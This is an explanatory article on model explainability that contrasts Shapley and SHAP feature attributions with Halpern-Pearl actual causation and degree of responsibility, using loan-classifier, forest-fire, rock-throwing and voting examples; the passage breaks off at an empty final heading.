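# Actual causation and degree of responsibility as alternatives to Shapley attribution

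## What is being asked, and how does a Shapley attribution answer it?

Feature attribution scores each input to a machine-learning model by how much it mattered to a particular output. One popular family of scores comes from the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of joint work. A smaller body of research starts from actual causation, the study of which events caused a particular outcome in a particular situation, and grades those causes by their degree of responsibility. Researchers have used both approaches to explain to people why a model gave a particular output, and the two can rank the same inputs differently.

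A bank's model rejects a customer's loan application, and the customer asks why. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to distinguish global from local explanations. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, perhaps for a developer or an auditor. A local explanation concerns one decision about one customer, which is what this customer wants. If the customer has made no recent credit inquiries, it helps little to hear that such inquiries weigh heavily across all applicants.

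The model is a classifier, a function from features to a label. A feature is a property such as "balance", and a feature value is that property's value in a particular case, such as "balance = $2,500". The classifier, L, outputs 1 for "rejected" and 0 for "approved". L may be a decision tree or a deep neural network, and both approaches can be applied without knowing which, as long as someone can enter feature values and read the label.

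### Dividing the proceeds of a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a number to every group of players. The number v(S) is what the members of S can secure by working together, and the empty group secures nothing. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley asked what such a game is worth to each player. Game theory assumed that players could put a number on any prospect, but it had no number for the prospect of having to play a game.

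Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gave the definition in its handiest form. Put the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and let them join one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the group's value changes when that player joins. The Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all orders. For a game with n players, the same average looks like this:

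φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

With two players there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to an average of two numbers:

φ₁ = ½ × ( v({1}) − v(∅) ) + ½ × ( v({1,2}) − v({2}) )

Suppose the first player can earn $10 alone, the second $20 alone, and the pair $50. The first player adds $10 by joining first and $30 by joining second, which averages to $20. The second adds $20 or $40, which averages to $30. These averages are the players' shares, and they add up to the $50 the pair earns.

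Shapley's own example involves gloves. One player owns a right glove and another a left; a pair sells for $1 and an odd glove for nothing. Whoever joins second completes the pair, so each gets 50 cents. If there is another right-glove owner, the left-glove owner's share rises to about 67 cents and each right-glove owner's drops to about 17. Under pure competition, the right gloves would sell for nothing because there are too many of them. The Shapley value still credits each right-glove owner because that owner completes the pair in one order out of six (the left glove first, then this owner), even though the other two players could still earn the dollar without that owner.

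Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable recipe among many. Shapley reached it from the other end, by writing down conditions that any fair division should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all. Textbooks usually list four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
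- Additivity: if two games are merged by adding their value functions, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Shapley's list had three, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets out, because his version of efficiency already covers the null player.

The three-glove game shows how these conditions determine the answer. In a simpler kind of game, a team game, any group containing every member of a named team gets $1, and any other group gets nothing. The first three conditions require the team to split the dollar equally and outsiders to get nothing. The three-glove game is the team game for the left glove and the first right glove, plus the team game for the left glove and the second right glove, minus the team game for all three players. Without the subtraction, the full group would collect $2 for a single pair. By additivity, the left-glove owner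 gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔, and each right-glove owner gets ½ − ⅓ = ⅙. Every cooperative game can be broken into team games in this way, with suitable amounts in place of the dollar, so no other rule can satisfy all the conditions.

Economists, geneticists and network engineers have used the Shapley value, for example to share profits between Internet providers and to rank genes by their importance to functions of the body (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024, *The Shapley Value in Database Management*).

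### From players to features

To explain a classifier this way, treat the features as the players. There is an obstacle, though. A game needs a value for every group of players, and most models cannot run on half an application. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, filled the gap with an average. Fix the features in S at the applicant's values, let the remaining features vary as they do in the population, and take the model's expected output:

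v(S) = E( L | the features in S take the applicant's values )

The SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) score of a feature is its Shapley value in this game. The function v is the average output over everyone when no features are fixed, and the output for this applicant when all of them are.

It follows that the scores add up to the difference between the two. Choose any order and reveal the applicant's feature values one at a time. The expected output starts at the population average, moves a little at each step, and finishes at the applicant's actual output. The steps must therefore sum to the finish minus the start. Since this holds for every order, it holds for the average over orders:

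sum of all SHAP scores = L(applicant) − E(L)

If the bank's model rejects 30% of applicants, E(L) = 0.3, so the scores sum to 0.7 for any rejected applicant and −0.3 for any approved one. Bertossi and colleagues observed in their experiments that individual scores can be negative even for a rejected applicant. With the labels used here, a negative score means that the feature value moved the expected output toward approval.

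Lundberg and Lee give the formula for a linear model with independent features, where a feature's Shapley score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If a bank's risk score rises by 2 points for every $1,000 of balance and the average balance is $1,500, an applicant's balance of $2,500 gets a Shapley score of 2 points. A balance of $1,500 gets zero, even though raising it by $1,000 would also add 2 points to the risk score.

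Lundberg and Lee also proved a uniqueness result for scores that add up in this way. One of its conditions, which they call consistency, has no counterpart in the list above. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, the feature's score does not fall.

The axioms single out one way of dividing the payoff of a given game, but they don't determine which game to use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares three ways of extending the Shapley value to models, including Lundberg and Lee's. Even "let the remaining features vary" has two readings, which *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts. On the observational reading, the average covers people who share the applicant's values for S, so a high income changes the expected balance. On the interventional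 reading, the average ignores that link and draws the remaining features from the whole population. If a model uses only balance, and income correlates with balance, the observational version can give income a score although the model never uses it. The interventional version gives income zero, and according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) it is the more common one in current work.

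### The but-for test

Someone who had never heard of game theory would probably answer the customer differently, by asking which feature value, had it been different, would have got the loan approved. This is the but-for test. Courts use it in injury cases, where an act counts as a cause only if the injury would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748. Many modern philosophers took it up after David Lewis published a counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, their claims took the form "event c caused event e". These are claims about singular or "actual" causation, as opposed to general claims about a population. The distinction corresponds to the one between explaining one rejection and describing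 the whole model.

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, runs the test on a classifier with four yes-or-no features. The input ⟨1, 0, 0, 1⟩ produces the label 0. Changing only the first value, from 1 to 0, flips the label, so that value is a but-for cause of the output (Bertossi's term is "counterfactual cause"). Changing only the second value leaves the label unchanged, and neither check requires averaging over a population.

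The test has trouble when more than one feature value is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the bank's model rejects anyone who has a high balance or many recent credit inquiries, and the customer has both. Changing only one of them would still leave the customer rejected. Neither feature value passes the test, so the customer hears that neither caused the rejection, even though each would have produced it alone. Law students meet the same puzzle in the case of two fires that merge and burn down a house, where either fire would have destroyed it.

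This is called overdetermination. The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle an instant before Billy's would have. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) presents actual causality as an extension of the but-for test to cover these two kinds of case.

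### Equations and interventions

Anyone who wants to repair the test has to be precise about what "had it been otherwise" means. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of variables together with equations for how each is determined by the others. Halpern illustrates it with a forest fire and three variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. L, for the length of this example, stands for lightning; MD for a match that an arsonist drops; FF for the fire. If either spark is enough, the equation for the fire is

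FF = max(L, MD)

and if the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, it is FF = min(L, MD). In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), these are the disjunctive and the conjunctive scenario. Background conditions, which the model takes as given, settle whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match. Variables of that background kind are exogenous, and those with equations of their own are endogenous. Only endogenous variables can be causes.

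An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. To ask what would have happened without the match, set MD to 0 and solve again. Halpern likens the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, because it works in one direction only. If a volcano sets the forest alight, FF becomes 1, but no lightning strikes as a result. Here is what follows when lightning and match have both in fact occurred:

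| Intervention | Fire if either spark is enough | Fire if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| Remove the match | yes | no |
| Remove the lightning | yes | no |
| Remove both | no | no |

The lightning and the match are each a but-for cause if the fire needs both, but neither is if either one is enough. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) defines a but-for cause by requiring that the candidate and the outcome both occurred, that some intervention on the candidate would have prevented the outcome, and that no smaller part of the candidate meets these conditions. By that definition, the lightning and the match together are a but-for cause in the disjunctive scenario, but this result gives no information about the lightning by itself.

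The Shapley value does credit the lightning. The two sparks are the players, the fire is a payoff of 1, and an absent player is a spark that never occurred. If the fire needs both sparks, this is the two-glove game, and each spark gets ½. If either spark is enough, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again averages ½. The but-for test credits neither spark in the disjunctive scenario, which seems too few. The Shapley value gives identical scores in both scenarios, although removing the match would have saved the forest in one and made no difference in the other. Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause allows the but-for test under a contingency, a hypothetical change to other variables. With the match removed, the fire does depend on the lightning.

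The bank case is simple to model in the same way. The features become endogenous variables, the classifier becomes the equation for the output, and changing a feature value becomes an intervention. The modeller must still decide, for example, whether the applicant's age is open to intervention or belongs to the background, which Bertossi leaves to each application, and whether a change in income would also change the balance. But the most important equation is the program the bank actually ran, so the model is much less open to dispute than a model of a forest fire.

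### Two questions in one "why?"

The customer's "why?" can therefore be asking how much each feature value contributed to the gap between this application's prediction and the average, or what this rejection depended on. SHAP scores are built to answer the first question. Woydt and colleagues argue that Shapley attributions in general quantify marginal contributions and do not identify singular causes. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that SHAP, by starting from the model's expected value, overlooks whether a feature is critical to the prediction. These critics have rival methods, and Lundberg and Lee defined their scores as changes in an expected prediction, so a defender could fairly reply that no one claimed the scores would identify causes.

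The difference still matters in practice to the bank. Suppose its marketing starts to attract riskier customers, and the same model now rejects 60% of applicants instead of 30%. The rejected customer's SHAP scores now sum to 0.4 instead of 0.7, even though the model and the application have not changed and the same changes to the application would still get the loan approved.

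## When does a feature value count as an actual cause?

Under Halpern and Pearl's contingencies, the customer's high balance and many inquiries can both count as causes of the rejection, because the rejection would have depended on either one if the other had been low. But if any contingency were allowed, almost anything that could ever affect an outcome would count as a cause of it, including Billy's rock, which never touched the bottle. Most of the definition, and most of the argument about it, concerns which contingencies to allow.

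### The three conditions

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the original definition. The candidate cause is X = x, where X may be one variable or several, and the outcome is φ. M is the structural causal model, and u is the background conditions. The sign ⊨ means "makes it true that", and square brackets mark interventions, so (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ means that φ would not have occurred if someone had set X to x′. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

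AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ

The cause and the outcome both happened. A match that nobody dropped did not start the fire.

AC2: The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ and w′ such that

- (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ
- (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of the other variables in Z, where z* stands for the values they actually had

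Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w′. Part (b) tests the contingency itself by requiring that the outcome return when X is set back to its actual value and W stays at w′. The outcome must also hold if any of the variables in Z are reset to their actual values. Chockler and Halpern suggest thinking of Z as the active causal process from X to the outcome, and of W as the variables outside that process.

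AC3: No proper subset of X satisfies AC2.

This removes padding. Without it, "Suzy threw the rock and sneezed" would be a cause of the broken bottle.

If W is empty, part (a) is the ordinary but-for test. Any single fact that passes that test is therefore an actual cause under all three versions of the definition.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw, both aim perfectly, and Suzy's rock arrives first. The simplest model has three variables: ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's, and BS for the bottle shattering, with

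BS = max(ST, BT)

To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we use the contingency that Billy does not throw. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so her throw is a cause. The same argument with the names exchanged makes Billy's throw a cause too. This happens because the model uses the same equation as the forest fire that needs only one spark, and that equation does not represent that only one rock hit the bottle.

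Halpern and Pearl add two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's:

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS = max(SH, BH)

In fact both threw, SH was 1 and BH was 0. Suzy's throw still passes with the same contingency as before. For Billy, try the mirror image, in which Suzy does not throw:

| With Suzy not throwing | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
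|---|---|---|
| Billy does not throw | no | no |
| Billy throws | yes | yes |
| Billy throws, and BH goes back to its actual value | no | no |

The top two rows satisfy AC2(a). The last row violates AC2(b), which requires the bottle to shatter in that row too. Billy's throw seems to matter under this contingency only because his rock hits the bottle, which is not what actually happened.

No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause. If BH is in W, the contingency fixes its value, so his throw, which affects the bottle only through BH, makes no difference. If BH is in Z, AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when BH is reset to 0, so Suzy's rock must hit. But then the bottle shatters whether or not Billy throws, and AC2(a) fails.

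### Original, updated and modified

Halpern and Pearl published the original version in 2001. In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case where it gives the wrong answer. A prisoner dies if a loader loads the first gunman's gun and the first gunman shoots, or if a second gunman loads and shoots his own. Suppose the loader loads the gun, the first gunman does not shoot, and the second gunman kills the prisoner. Loading the first gun passes the original test, under the contingency that the first gunman shoots and the second does not, but it should not be a cause of the death because nobody fired that gun.

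The updated version, from 2005, tightens AC2(b) by requiring the outcome to persist when we impose any part of the contingency, as well as all of it. In the prisoner example, loading the gun fails this condition. If the second gunman holds his fire and the first gunman does what he actually did, the prisoner lives even though the loader has loaded the gun.

Halpern's modified version, from 2015, is simpler. A contingency may no longer change anything. It may only freeze variables at the values they actually had:

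AC2 (modified): there are a set W and values x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ, where w* stands for the actual values of W

There is no part (b) because it would hold automatically. When X and W all have their actual values, events unfold as they did. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we freeze BH at 0. If she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still missed, the bottle would be intact. Freezing variables cannot show that Billy's throw is a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

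The modified version's simplicity has a drawback in cases of overdetermination. In the forest fire that needs only one spark, the original and updated versions count the lightning and the match as separate causes. The modified version doesn't let us suppose the match absent when testing the lightning, so neither is a cause by itself, and the cause is the pair. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* calls each member "part of a cause" and notes that these parts often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. An advantage of the modified version is that it distinguishes this fire from the one that needs both sparks, where each spark is a cause by itself.

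| Version | Contingencies allowed | Form of a cause | Is loading the unfired gun a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any change that passes AC2(b) | Always a single fact | Yes |
| Updated (2005) | Any change that passes AC2(b), both whole and in part | Usually a single fact, sometimes a set | No |
| Modified (2015) | None but freezing variables at their actual values | A single fact or a set | No |

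Halpern and Pearl at first believed that causes under the updated version were always single facts too, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that they can combine several facts. The modified version is the strictest of the three. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the modified version is also a cause under the other two.

### A classifier has only two layers

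A classifier is a simpler causal model than the examples with rocks and gunmen. Kelly and Chockler (2025) define one for images in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. Each pixel is a variable, equal to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a mask covers it. The output is 1 if the classifier still gives the original label. The only arrows run from each pixel to the output. A loan model has the same structure, with feature values in place of pixels.

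In such a model, the modified AC2 requires only that some change to X alters the output. AC2 also lets us hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values, and here that has no effect. When we change the balance, for example, the number of inquiries stays the same whether or not we fix it, because no equation connects the two. AC3 adds that no smaller set will do. An actual cause of a classifier's output is therefore exactly a minimal change set, a set of features that can be changed to alter the output and no proper subset of which can do so. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) use this step in a proof. They take a smallest set of inputs whose change makes the outcome false and show that it is an actual cause with W empty.

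For the customer with two sufficient reasons for rejection, the minimal change set is {balance, inquiries}. A but-for cause is a minimal change set with one member. Kelly and Chockler follow Halpern's convention that part of a cause is a cause, so a feature value is a cause if its feature belongs to at least one minimal change set.

When every feature has only two possible values, the updated version produces the same list in a different way. If a feature value passes the updated test under some contingency, we can remove every change the contingency doesn't need. Changing the feature along with the remaining features alters the output, but changing only some of them doesn't, so together they form a minimal change set. Conversely, if a feature belongs to a minimal change set, its value passes the test under the contingency that changes the rest of that set.

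When variables can take more than two values, the modified and updated versions can list different causes. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Removing A's share would save the fish but removing B's would not, so only A is a cause under the modified version. Under the updated version, B is also a cause, provided that A could have dumped an intermediate amount such as 30 kilograms, because B's share would then have made the difference. A credit model that adds up points and compares the total with a threshold has the same structure, so whether a feature is a cause under the updated version can depend on which values another feature might have taken.

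The original version can go wrong even when every feature has two values. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (a) and the loan is either not large (¬b) or backed by collateral (x):

f = a ∧ (¬b ∨ x)

Here 1 means approval. The applicant has no steady income, wants a small loan and offers no collateral, so the input is (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. These are all the possible changes:

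| Features changed | New input (a, b, x) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| a and b | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| a and x | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| b and x | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| a, b and x | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

Three sets of changes lead to approval, and all of them include a. Since a alone is enough, {a} is the only minimal set. The missing income is therefore the only cause of the rejection under both the modified and updated versions.

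Under the original version, the missing collateral is also a cause. Take the contingency a = b = 1, an applicant with an income who wants a large loan. With x = 0 the output is 0, as AC2(b) requires, and with x = 1 it is 1, as AC2(a) requires. The updated version rules this out because it also requires the output to stay 0 when only part of the contingency is imposed, and with a = 1, b left at 0 and x = 0, the bank approves. The case has the same structure as the prisoner's, with the collateral in the loader's role. Telling this applicant that a lack of collateral caused the rejection would be both incorrect and bad advice, because a small loan needs no collateral.

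The problem arises because changing b undoes the effect of changing a. In a classifier where further changes never undo a successful one, the original version agrees with the other two. Bertossi uses the original test when he applies actual causality to classifiers. He looks for a set of contingent changes that don't flip the label by themselves but do once the candidate changes too, and x = 0 passes this test. Bertossi also proves that the actual causes of a fault in a circuit are exactly the members of minimal diagnoses, the smallest sets of components whose failure would explain the fault. But his proof concerns circuit models in which every superset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis, so further changes never undo a successful one. For classifiers in general, it is safer to use minimal change sets directly.

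### Which variables, and which contingencies?

Adding two variables to the model changed Billy's throw from a cause to a non-cause. Critics find this worrying, and it also happens in other examples. In one, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the train arrives anyway because the tracks rejoin. If the model has one variable for the track taken, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival under any version of the definition. If it has two variables, one for each track, that record whether the track is blocked, the flip is a cause under the original and updated versions. If its variables record whether the train went left and whether it went right, the flip is a cause under all three versions.

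Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, replies that the critics' examples are underdescribed. Each fits two stories that prompt different intuitions, and extra variables make clear which story is meant. The naive bottle model, for instance, fits a story in which both rocks hit at once, and in that story Billy's throw is a cause. This seems right about the examples, but it lets a modeller who wants a particular answer look for variables that produce it. Rosenberg and Glymour, reviewing Halpern's book *Actual Causality* under the same title, list the subjectivity of model-building among the theory's difficulties.

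A classifier narrows the choice of causal model but still leaves more than one option. Suppose the bank's program first works out a reason code, "balance only", "inquiries only" or "both", and rejects the applicant if any of the three applies. It accepts and rejects the same people as before. But if the model includes the codes as variables, we can freeze "inquiries only" at its actual value of "no" and then lower the balance. No code then applies, and the program approves the loan. The balance is now a cause by itself, whereas before it was only part of one. Halpern discusses the same construction for the forest fire and considers the result desirable, because someone who puts the mechanism into the model presumably cares about it. The two-layer model therefore suits someone who wants to know how the output depended on the application, rather than how the program reached it internally.

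A related complaint is that the definitions allow contingencies that are possible but far-fetched. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, nobody has poisoned it, and the man survives. Most people would deny that the antidote was a cause of his survival. Under the original and updated versions it is a cause, and under the modified version it is part of a cause, because the man would have died if the coffee had contained poison and no antidote. The problem carries over to classifiers because this is a two-layer model, in which {poison, antidote} is a minimal change set.

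Halpern concluded in 2008 that there must be more to causality than the equations, and added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. A world where the coffee is poisoned is less normal than the actual one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern had already considered a similar idea in 2004, a list of "allowable settings" that would rule out unreasonable contingencies. For loan applications, such a list might exclude a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

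Rosenberg and Glymour object that adding normality can make the definition fail in the cases it was built to handle. The modified version counts Suzy's throw as a cause by imagining that she doesn't throw, that Billy does, and that his rock misses. Given Billy's perfect aim, that is not a normal world. If it is ruled out, the cause becomes the two throws together. Halpern answers that a miss by Billy does not seem so abnormal, which Rosenberg and Glymour paraphrase as "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". Their criticism is fair, but it applies only to the modified version. The original and updated versions can still count Suzy's throw as a cause by using the normal contingency in which Billy doesn't throw.

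### Beckers's rival definition

The philosopher Sander Beckers thinks that testing definitions against examples and patching them cannot settle what counts as an actual cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) returns to the idea, which Pearl started from and later abandoned, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of facts that is sufficient for the effect. Beckers combines six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition, but none is equivalent to the original or updated version.

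He prefers a different one of the twelve definitions. Roughly, X = x causes the outcome if, together with some other actual facts, it guarantees the outcome through a network of intermediate variables, whatever values the variables outside that network take. X must also have another possible value that would not guarantee the outcome through that network or any part of it.

His best evidence is a set of six variations on the prisoner. In all of them the loader loads the first gunman's gun and the second gunman shoots. They differ in whether the first gunman also shoots, and in how the two gunmen influence each other. The entries show whether loading the gun is a cause, with parts of causes counted as causes:

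| First gunman | Link between the gunmen | Original | Updated | Modified | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoots | none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| shoots | the first copies the second | yes | no | no | yes |
| shoots | the second copies the first | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| holds fire | none | yes | no | no | no |
| holds fire | the first shoots only if the second does not | yes | yes | no | no |
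| holds fire | the second shoots only if the first does not | yes | yes | yes | no |

Beckers's answer depends only on whether anyone fired the loaded gun. The updated and modified versions give answers that vary with the link between the gunmen, and it is hard to see why that link should affect whether an unfired gun killed someone. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) uses the case in the last row to argue against the modified version, and proposes a later definition in the same family. Under that definition, a chain of facts must connect the cause to the outcome, and each fact must be a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the next. The cause must also have an alternative value that would not have led to the outcome along the same chain.

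Beckers's definition also gives an odd result in one of his examples, where a fact counts as a cause although no intervention on the other variables would make the outcome depend on it. He finds it plausible either to call the fact a cause or not, but readers who chose actual causation because of the but-for test may disagree.

The definitions largely agree for classifiers. In the two rows without a link, Beckers's definition matches the updated and modified versions, and it matches the modified version in any model with independent inputs and one output. If a feature belongs to a minimal change set, then fixing it and everything outside the set guarantees the output, because changing the rest of the set cannot alter it. Releasing the feature removes that guarantee, so its value is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Conversely, if fixing a feature completes a set that guarantees the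 output, then releasing it allows some set of changes to alter the output, and any minimal such set must include the feature.

This result conflicts with one of Beckers's own examples. Five ranch hands vote 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the first disagrees with all four others, the first hand's choice wins. Otherwise the majority rules. The outcome is 1, and it seems wrong to call the three votes against it causes. The modified version makes each of them part of a cause, and Halpern gets the intuitive answer only by adding variables for the rule that applied. Beckers reports that his definition identifies the first two votes as the causes without these extra variables. But the first, third, fourth and fifth votes also guarantee the outcome. If the second hand votes 1, the first two agree, and if the second votes 0, the first disagrees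 with all the others and decides. The guarantee fails without the third vote, so the third vote is a cause under Beckers's definition too.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, says that various notions of actual causation become indistinguishable when inputs are independent. He thinks inputs rarely are independent, at least for anyone who wants to act on the explanation, since a change in income may bring a change in savings. Rosenberg and Glymour's counterexample shows how dependence can affect which inputs count as causes. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, all of them shoot at once, and any one shot would have been enough. Under the modified version of the definition, only the leader is a cause of the death, because without his order nobody would have fired. Halpern accepts this verdict, but Rosenberg and Glymour call it morally intolerable, though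 they grant that for a machine the definition correctly identifies the component to replace.

The gang's case can also arise in the bank example. Suppose customers with high balances go on to make many credit inquiries, and those with low balances do not. If the model contains only the program, the balance and the inquiries are together the cause of the rejection. If the model also includes an equation for the customers' behaviour, the balance becomes the only cause under the modified version, although the program has not changed.

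## How is degree of responsibility calculated?

Actual causation only sorts facts into causes and non-causes. If Mr. B beats Mr. G 11–0, each of the eleven votes is a cause of the win, or part of one under the modified version. If he wins 6–5, each of his six votes is also a cause, but a single vote seems to matter more than it does in the 11–0 win. Chockler and Halpern introduced degree of responsibility in 2004 to express that difference.

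### Counting the changes

The degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome φ is

- 0 if X = x is not an actual cause of φ
- 1/(k + 1) if it is

Here k is the smallest number of variables whose values must change for φ to depend on X. Only contingencies that satisfy AC2 count, and a variable that stays at its actual value does not add to k. A but-for cause has k = 0, so its responsibility is 1.

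For the first voter in the 11–0 election, the calculation goes like this:

- If nobody else switches, the voter's own switch makes the vote 10–1, and Mr. B still wins.
- If four others switch first, the vote is 7–4. The voter's switch makes it 6–5, and Mr. B still wins.
- If five others switch first, the vote is 6–5. The voter's switch makes it 5–6, and Mr. G wins.

So k = 5, and each of the eleven voters has responsibility 1/6. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any of his voters could have reversed the result alone, so each has responsibility 1. Mr. G's five voters have responsibility 0, because switching their votes could only have helped Mr. B.

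To calculate Shapley values for the same elections, we define a game in which a group of voters has the value 1 if it could have changed the result by voting differently while everyone else voted as before, and 0 if it could not. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use games of this kind to divide responsibility among agents. Suppose voters join the group one at a time in random order. At 11–0, it takes six voters to change the result, so the sixth to join adds 1. All eleven are equally likely to be sixth, so each gets 1/11. At 6–5, the first of Mr. B's voters to join adds 1, so each of his six voters gets 1/6 and the other five get 0.

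| Vote | Responsibility of each winning voter | Sum over all voters | Shapley share of each winning voter | Sum over all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 3½ | 1/7 | 1 |
| 8–3 | 1/3 | 2⅔ | 1/8 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1⅚ | 1/11 | 1 |

The Shapley shares always add up to 1, the value of the full group, because of efficiency. Degrees of responsibility need not, because each one separately measures how close the election was to depending on that voter's vote. At 6–5, changing any one of the six winning votes would have changed the result, so all six voters have responsibility 1. Halpern warns that the number does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. It is also not a percentage of the outcome, so a balance with responsibility 1/2 for a rejection is not "half the reason" for it.

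Degree of responsibility also differs between the two forest fires, even though the Shapley values are the same. The lightning and the match each have responsibility 1/2 if either alone would start the fire, and 1 if it takes both. Likewise, the customer's high balance and many inquiries each have responsibility 1/2 if the bank rejects people for either one, and 1 if it rejects only people with both.

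A fixed total is useful for dividing damages. If it takes two rocks to break a $100 bottle, and Suzy and Billy throw one each, both have responsibility 1, which doesn't help a court split the $100. Chockler and Halpern also compare a voter who decides an election 1–0 with one of the hundred on the winning side of a 100–99 vote. Both have responsibility 1, although the second could reasonably object that 99 other people voted the same way. Their Shapley shares are 1 and 1/100. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, and they report that Halpern was working on a Shapley-based definition to separate such cases.

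Still, it is not obvious that a measure of responsibility should satisfy Shapley's conditions. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study how responsible each fact in a database is for a query's answer. They point out that Shapley wrote his conditions for games whose payoffs have a unit, such as dollars. For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, they find that only two of the four conditions require something clearly desirable. A loan rejection is also a yes-or-no outcome. The null-player condition is easier to defend, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites it in support of a Shapley-based degree of responsibility. But Chockler and Halpern's measure also meets that condition, since a feature that never affects the output is never a cause of it.

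### Suzy's responsibility in two models

In the naive model of the broken bottle, it takes one change, removing Billy's throw, to make the outcome depend on Suzy's. Her responsibility is therefore 1/2, and so is Billy's.

In the refined model, which has extra variables for whose rock hits, Suzy's responsibility is 1. Under the contingency in which Billy throws and his rock does not hit, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. This contingency matches what actually happened, so k = 0. Billy's throw is not a cause in this model, so his responsibility is 0.

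If the allowable settings exclude the contingency in which Billy misses, because he never does, the next-best contingency is that Billy does not throw. This requires one change, so Suzy's degree of responsibility returns to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern seem to prefer this figure, since they give it in their introduction, where they say that responsibility measures to some extent whether there were other potential causes.

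Degree of responsibility also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a modeller describes the 11–0 election with one variable for the first voter and a single variable for the other ten. Changing five of those ten votes now counts as one change, so the first voter's responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Something similar can happen with a classifier. Suppose a bank rejects anyone who has a high balance or whom any credit agency reports as having made many inquiries, and a customer has a high balance and such reports from three agencies. The balance has responsibility 1/2 if the program stores the reports as one feature and 1/4 if it stores them as three, although the bank makes exactly the same decisions. The balance's Shapley value also falls from 1/2 to 1/4 in the game based on which groups of features could change the output.

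### When the cause is a set

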